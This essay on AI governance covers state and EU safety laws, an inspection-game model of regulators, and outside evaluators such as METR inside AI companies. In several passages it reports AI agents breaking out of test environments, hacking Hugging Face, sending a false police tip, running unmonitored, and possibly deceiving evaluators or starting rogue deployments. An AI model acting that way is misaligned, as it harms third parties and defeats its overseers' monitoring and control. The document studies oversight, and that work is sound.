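Grading companies on their public documents and questionnaire answers works well for finding weakened policies and missing reports. It is much worse at finding hidden defection, because a company that skips a test does not mention it in either place. A single overall grade can also hide important changes, since a developer could publish a better whistleblower policy, review less of its models' code and keep the same grade. Rivals can therefore treat a falling grade as evidence that a company has openly weakened its safety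 practices, but they can't conclude from a stable grade that its oversight has stayed the same.

| Change | Who could see it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its commitment to pause (2026) | Anyone | Open retreat |
| OpenAI allows itself to lower requirements if a rival takes risks (2025) | Anyone | Open retreat |
| Four companies weaken earlier commitments, as the AI Safety Index found (2026) | Anyone who compares the texts | Open retreat |
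| Anthropic misses some of its own testing requirements (by 2024) | Only Anthropic, until it reported them | Late disclosure |
| Agents break out of test environments (2026) | The company, and sometimes outside researchers; later everyone | Late or missing disclosure |
| OpenAI shortens its testing (2025) | Staff and testers | Known only through insiders |

### What California requires

Lawmakers then made some of these practices compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on its capabilities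 and the results of their safety assessments.

The companies must also give the California Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026). This gives the state regular information about internal deployment, which neither it nor rival companies had before. But the summary is confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so competitors learn nothing from it unless the state acts.

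Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would have to qualify in some other way, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

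The law forbids companies from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who notices that nobody is reviewing the code any more, even though that engineer could be the best witness that a company has quietly weakened its oversight.

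Only the Attorney General can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state will probably catch only fairly blatant breaches. It adds that a company could promise to do almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. The governor vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required independent audits, and SB 53 does not require them. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

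Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so quickly that strict rules may soon be out of date, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. They think SB 53 helps because it relies on companies to design their own precautions and produces evidence on which lawmakers can base stricter rules. They accept that California still has to strengthen the system for checking what companies say.

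OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The game theory suggests a possible motive, since a company that already expects close attention gives up little by accepting stricter rules and gains if its rivals have to follow them too.

### New York and the European Union

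New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to the same group of large developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. These developers must register with a new state office called DIGIT, publish safety frameworks and send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one has happened. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

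Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), published in January 2026 before New York had settled its final text, lists employee whistleblower protection as a feature of California's law but not New York's. However, anyone may report a suspected incident to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

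The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send a safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they publish summaries only where necessary to reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

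| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What rivals can read** | Safety frameworks; reports on released models | Safety frameworks; reports on released models | Summaries, where necessary |
| **What only the government receives** | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Full frameworks and model reports |
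| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for some employees, who can sue | Anyone may report an incident | EU whistleblower rules apply since August 2026 |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
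| **Enforcement in late 2026** | In force; no penalty made public | Begins in January 2027 | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

All three laws give governments more information than they give competitors. A company might still trust a rival to behave well if it believed the government would notice a breach and act visibly. California's first year offers some evidence about whether a government would notice and whether it would act.

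### The first disputes in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive had said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and saw no sign that OpenAI had introduced them.

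*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it needed these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disputed this. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

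The Midas Project could make the allegation because the framework and the safety report were both public. Settling it would require an authority that could interpret the framework's wording and examine OpenAI's internal tests. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and by early December 2026 there was no public finding, penalty or lawsuit over the release. Rivals therefore couldn't tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still investigating or had never opened an investigation.

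California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the case.

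Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

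The lawsuit shows that a state is willing to act after a widely known accident. It is much weaker evidence that a state would find a cut in oversight that had caused no accident. Even with a subpoena, Bonta's office depended on the company's cooperation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions, leaving the full extent of the problem unknown.

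### The inspection game

A regulator that wants to find violations before they cause harm has to decide how often to inspect. The standard model of this decision is the inspection game. Suppose an AI company gains $4 million by quietly cutting the human review it promised. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million and always detects a cut. The regulator then fines the company $10 million and has the review restored in time to prevent harm. If the regulator misses a cut, the public suffers $5 million in harm, which the regulator counts as its own loss. The first number in each pair is the company's payoff, in millions of dollars.

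| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its promise** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Company cuts review** | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |

Let p be the probability of an inspection. Cutting review is worth 4 − 10p to the company, and keeping its promise is worth nothing. A violation is therefore deterred when

$$p \times \text{penalty} > \text{gain}$$

Here that means inspecting more than 40% of the time.

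But a regulator that is free to choose will not keep this up. If it is sure the company is complying, it stops inspecting to save money. The company then cuts review, which gives the regulator a reason to start inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The regulator inspects 40% of the time, which makes the company indifferent between complying and cheating. The company cheats 20% of the time, which makes the regulator's expected loss from not inspecting, 0.2 × 5 = 1, equal to the cost of an inspection.

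Raising the penalty makes the regulator inspect less but doesn't change how often the company cheats, an effect the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989. If the fine doubles to 20, inspecting 20% of the time is enough to make the company indifferent between cheating and complying, so the regulator inspects half as often. The company still cheats 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the regulator's costs.

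| Penalty | How often the regulator inspects | How often the company cheats | How often it cheats undetected | Regulator's average cost | Average cost if it commits to inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1 | Just over 0.4 |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 16% | 1 | Just over 0.2 |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 1 | Just over 0.1 |

When penalties are higher, the company cheats just as often and the regulator misses more of the violations, so a rival that judged the law by the size of its fines would be too optimistic about the company's compliance.

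The last column shows what changes if the regulator commits in advance to an inspection rate and the company believes it. With a penalty of 10, a rate slightly above 40% makes the company comply all the time, and the regulator pays only for the inspections. Higher penalties are then useful because they let the regulator deter the company with fewer inspections. It is hard, though, to keep inspecting a company that always complies. A legislature could help by writing the rate into law or by giving the regulator money that it can spend only on inspections.

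The perverse effect of higher penalties depends on the regulator adjusting its inspections freely. A real agency with a fixed staff and an annual plan may inspect about as often after a legislature raises fines, which would give the company more reason to comply. In the model, making inspections cheaper reduces violations directly. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, the company would cheat 10% of the time instead of 20%. Tips from employees have a similar effect because they help the regulator decide where to look. Political pressure has the opposite effect. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, and a regulator that expects a fight with the federal government will have more reason to avoid inspections.

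### Applying the condition to the new laws

For many violations, the American penalties look too small to deter a company at any rate of inspection. A company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the main duties in California and New York, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a safety test lets it release a model early and gain more than $1 million in profit, a single California fine will not deter it even if the state is certain to find out. The company could lose more from fines for several violations, a court order or a damaged reputation. The maximum European fine rises with turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, it is $300 million, and a 10% chance of paying that would deter a violation worth up to $30 million.

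Inspectors may also miss a cut in review even when they see the company's records. If an inspection in the example finds a cut only half the time, the regulator has to inspect more than 80% of the time instead of 40%. If an inspection finds a cut less than 40% of the time, even constant inspection is not enough.

None of the three laws provides for surprise inspections at a fixed rate. Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, comes closer by adding independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A compulsory audit solves the commitment problem because the regulator can't cancel it when a company seems to be behaving well. However, a company that knows when the auditor is coming can restore its reviews just in time for the audit.

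These laws also punish companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In California, a developer that wants to cut review can avoid the fine by publishing a weaker framework within 30 days of the change. This is better for its rivals than a secret cut, because they can see it. But a developer can also keep its framework so vague that almost any conduct complies, and then even a perfect inspector would find no violation. For inspections to deter companies from secretly cutting oversight, the law would have to set a minimum level of oversight, or at least require promises that an inspector can test, such as having a person review a certain share of code changes.

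## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An inspector needs to see a company's internal records to test its promises. In 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, saw more of these records than any other outsider. METR has no legal powers and depends on companies to let it in. But it could compare internal evidence with what the companies had published, so its work gives some idea of how much rivals and governments were missing.

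### A month of access to four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR reviewed non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tested their internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR (2026) says it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could withhold their own non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the public report.

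METR called the exercise a pilot and worded its main conclusion cautiously, saying that agents inside the companies "plausibly" could have started a small rogue deployment. It also said that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. This statement is useful because readers of a redacted report usually can't tell whether the missing passages are important.

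Evaluators with closer access could find specific weaknesses. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A rival could not have learned about them from Anthropic's safety framework.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that estimate how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly (METR, 2026). An evaluator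 can therefore improve a company's public statements before rivals have to react to them.

The next report came in August. It was 186 pages long and covered three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). One was misalignment in high-stakes settings, where models with important responsibilities might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low.

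In its review of that section, published on 20 October, METR tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

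A rival that read only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's oversight. The reason METR gave for the low risk is also temporary, because the risk will rise if Anthropic's models become more capable and its monitoring stays the same.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's most detailed study measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

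METR described this estimate as very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but much less confident in attributing roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. Employees had said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

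Much of the evidence came from models that rivals could not see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of deployment lag lets a firm build a lead before its rivals can respond.

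METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. In its report, METR includes a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should for a question this important.

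Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence of the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

Some disagreement remained. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

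| METR's work in 2026 | What public evidence suggested | What internal evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Little, since developers have no standard way of reporting on internal models | Agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment |
| October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's monitoring was fairly strong | Withheld examples made it look weaker |
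| November study of acceleration | Progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, according to a document on the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.9 times as fast with unreleased models included; the main reasons remain redacted |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. By November, outsiders could have guessed the speed of Anthropic's progress fairly well, but they were much less able to judge what was causing it or whether it would continue.

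### The proposals of autumn 2026

METR was still working on this study when Dario Amodei proposed making such access permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he called for three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company was following its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

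Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's plan, embedding outside evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The companies were more cautious when they negotiated the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Other evaluators get less:

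| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, and the evaluator can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

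On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

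Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not set a single testing method. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and publication is not one of the accord's four layers. A company could therefore follow the accord fully without its rivals learning anything new about its oversight.

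Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Elon Musk wanted leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release, while Demis Hassabis had proposed an American standards body similar to the one that oversees stockbrokers. Musk's plan would let companies gather their own evidence about rivals' models. But testing a finished model does not reveal how carefully its developer reviews code or monitors internal agents, and it would show competitors how capable the model is.

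In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, audits and limits on speed. Illinois's law partly meets this proposal with independent audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that these audits become compulsory in January 2028 and that developers will have to publish summaries.

### What an evaluator changes in the game

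An evaluator can turn a fact known only inside one company into a signal that all its rivals share. Suppose that, in the two-developer game with a discount factor of 0.9, an evaluator detects 30% of cuts in oversight and wrongly reports a cut in 1% of periods, so the gap between the two rates is 0.29. If the evaluator publishes its findings, the developers can sustain cooperation with a trigger strategy, which requires a gap of only about 0.06. If each developer had a private source of the same quality instead, the belief-free strategy would fail, because it requires a gap of at least 0.37.

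Some findings will not have this effect, because the company redacts them or its rivals do not believe them. In this example, cooperation survives if about one adverse finding in five is both published and believed. But companies are likely to resist publishing serious findings more than trivial ones, so the findings that matter most may be the least likely to be published.

Rivals' trust in an evaluator matters most when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has cut its oversight, and an independent evaluator would find 80% of cuts and never make a false accusation. A clean report lowers the rival's estimate to about 8%. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the company controls the evaluator, which would then approve anything, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 20%. An adverse report would be convincing in either case,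 because an evaluator under the company's control would not publish one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore easier to believe than an equally confident endorsement.

Evaluators at one company are not enough to sustain cooperation. If they work only at Anthropic, OpenAI can check whether Anthropic has weakened its oversight, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. Anthropic's pledge may encourage rivals to make similar ones, but until the rivals carry out their pledges, Anthropic has little more reason to trust them than before.

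The findings also have to cover the conduct that the companies want to control. METR's November report mainly showed rivals that Anthropic was advancing quickly, which is not a breach while the companies have no agreed limit on the pace of development. McCandlish's concern about giving others a roadmap is reasonable for research methods but is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about monitoring. For example, an evaluator could report how often staff checked an AI system's work without revealing how the company had trained the system.

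Publishing a finding does not correct the problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the deficiencies evaluators find. If no law requires companies to fix them, evaluators have to rely on rivals, customers or investors to react.

### Payment, access and numbers

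An evaluator that depends on a company for income may hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for its work as an evaluator. Anthropic admits that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (CNBC, 2026), and would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

METR is in a stronger position because it relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It does accept model access and computing credits from the companies for its research.

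Even a well-funded evaluator needs a company's permission to work inside it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies grant access voluntarily. He attributes short testing periods and restricted access to this dependence. Companies can also choose which evaluators to admit. A member in the cartel cases would have had a similar advantage if it could pick the accountant who checked its sales reports.

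One remedy is for the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organizations", and California's governor signed two bills on such organizations in September. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit that proposed these organizations, Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Licensing would help with this only if the government could revoke a lenient evaluator's licence. If companies could still choose among licensed evaluators, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

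Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have much bigger teams of resident examiners. His objection applies more to rare failures than to frequent ones. If a company has let 100 code changes through without the promised review, evaluators who read a random 5% of all changes have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. If they check 5% of safety tests in the same way, they have only a 5% chance of finding a single skipped test.

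Evaluators may also examine the wrong version of a system. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). All these arrangements also assume that the company is not trying to deceive its evaluators. METR acknowledged in a 2025 review of Anthropic that its own practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

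### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, who may worry about what they are allowed to say. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine internal records of the incident. METR released a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

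CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his statement that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was his communication with METR. He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

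OpenAI gave a different account. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The company said it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

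Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is correct. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not disclose, and a company that lets evaluators in still has to protect secrets that would help its rivals or attackers. But the dismissals could make evaluation less effective even if OpenAI's account is true. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If employees stop volunteering information, an evaluator will find fewer problems even with the same formal access, and rivals would not see the difference.

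Shortly after the dismissals, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on evaluators' access. Private interviews would help only if employees knew in advance what they could say. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report serious risks, but an ordinary conversation with an evaluator may not count as a report. A written rule that employees may answer any question from an embedded evaluator, except in a few listed categories, would protect both sides better. Anthropic's arrangement comes close, since it lets staff share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

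### Whether the schemes protect the leading companies

Some critics suspect that the leading companies support outside evaluation out of self-interest. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that several experts thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related criticism, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

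The concern that the accord could keep smaller companies out is plausible because evaluation has fixed costs. If an embedded team costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The six companies that signed the accord will also meet to set standards and could choose ones that fit their own methods. An agreement among competitors to do more safety work can be hard to distinguish from an agreement to keep others out.

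A size threshold reduces the first problem. The Illinois audit requirement spares small firms by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second problem is harder, because only a few companies know what effective oversight of a frontier model involves. If a regulator or a pooled fund appointed the evaluators and published the standards, new companies could at least see what they had to do. The companies' self-interest doesn't make their proposals wrong, since in the theory of repeated games an agreement lasts only if keeping it is in each member's interest.

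### Failures that a company does not notice

So far, the company has known more than its evaluators and rivals, but companies sometimes overestimate what they know. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one of them, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, when the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

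OpenAI also failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face. According to Galetti's *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (2026), Hugging Face discovered the attack and at first attributed it to unknown attackers. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, one of the failings listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

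A company in this position can honestly tell its rivals that its oversight is working and still be wrong. Evaluators who rely on its incident records will repeat the mistake, because the records don't include failures the company hasn't detected. Rivals can't easily tell whether a company that discloses a failure late has only just discovered it or knew and kept quiet. If they treat every late disclosure as a betrayal, companies will have less reason to search their records for old failures.

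An outside evaluator can check a company's oversight by testing its monitoring directly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to examine whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. For example, an evaluator could stage 50 harmless violations without warning the monitoring team and record how many it detects and how quickly. If the evaluator reports that the team found 45 within a day, rivals learn something about the company's oversight without learning how capable its models are. However, staged violations may be easier to detect than real ones, especially those a model is trying to hide.

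## Verifying AI development by technical means

METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's permission. To find out whether a rival abroad had slowed down, a company would need evidence outside the rival's control. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies used a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" to ask for help in producing such evidence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

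The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and notes that it asks for preparation, not for a slowdown now. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

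Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explains why companies want such verification. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objects that Anthropic's discussion of a pause never mentions China. He thinks a global pause is unachievable without China.

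Under an offer like Anthropic's, a rival that has stopped but cannot prove it gets no pause in return, just as if the evidence showed it had not stopped.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The developer or state first declares what it did with its chips, including which models it trained, with what data and code. A verifier then has to check four things:

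- The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared work.
- The models have the properties that the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous abilities.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

Many proposals focus on computing power because it is physical. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) point out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of it, mostly in large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that an agreement can set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and that verifiers must then account for all computing above it.

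The advisers' optimism can be consistent with Anthropic's warning because the two describe different things. A building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, but detecting it is much easier than telling whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verifying compliance with a rule does not show that it was the right rule. A state could prove that every training run stayed below a limit, and the limit could still be too high.

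### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. One consists of security features built into AI chips, which could log traces of what the chips do. Two use devices separate from the chips. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone, so that the system still works if one fails.

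The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. The technical layers could leave less room for error, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

Combining layers raises the detection probability but can also raise the number of false alarms. Suppose three independent layers each detect 30% of violations and each raise a false alarm in 1% of innocent periods. If inspectors act when any layer raises an alarm, they detect 66% of violations, but false alarms rise to 3%. If they act only when at least two layers agree, they detect 22% of violations and false alarms fall to 0.03%. In the two-developer game with a shared signal and a discount factor of 0.9, either rule can sustain cooperation. The stricter rule wastes less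 of the value of cooperation, which fits Pearce's advice to react severely but only to strong evidence.

The verification layers may not be independent. Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on the same employees, so a team that keeps a secret in interviews may well not report it through a whistleblower programme either.

### Accounting for every chip

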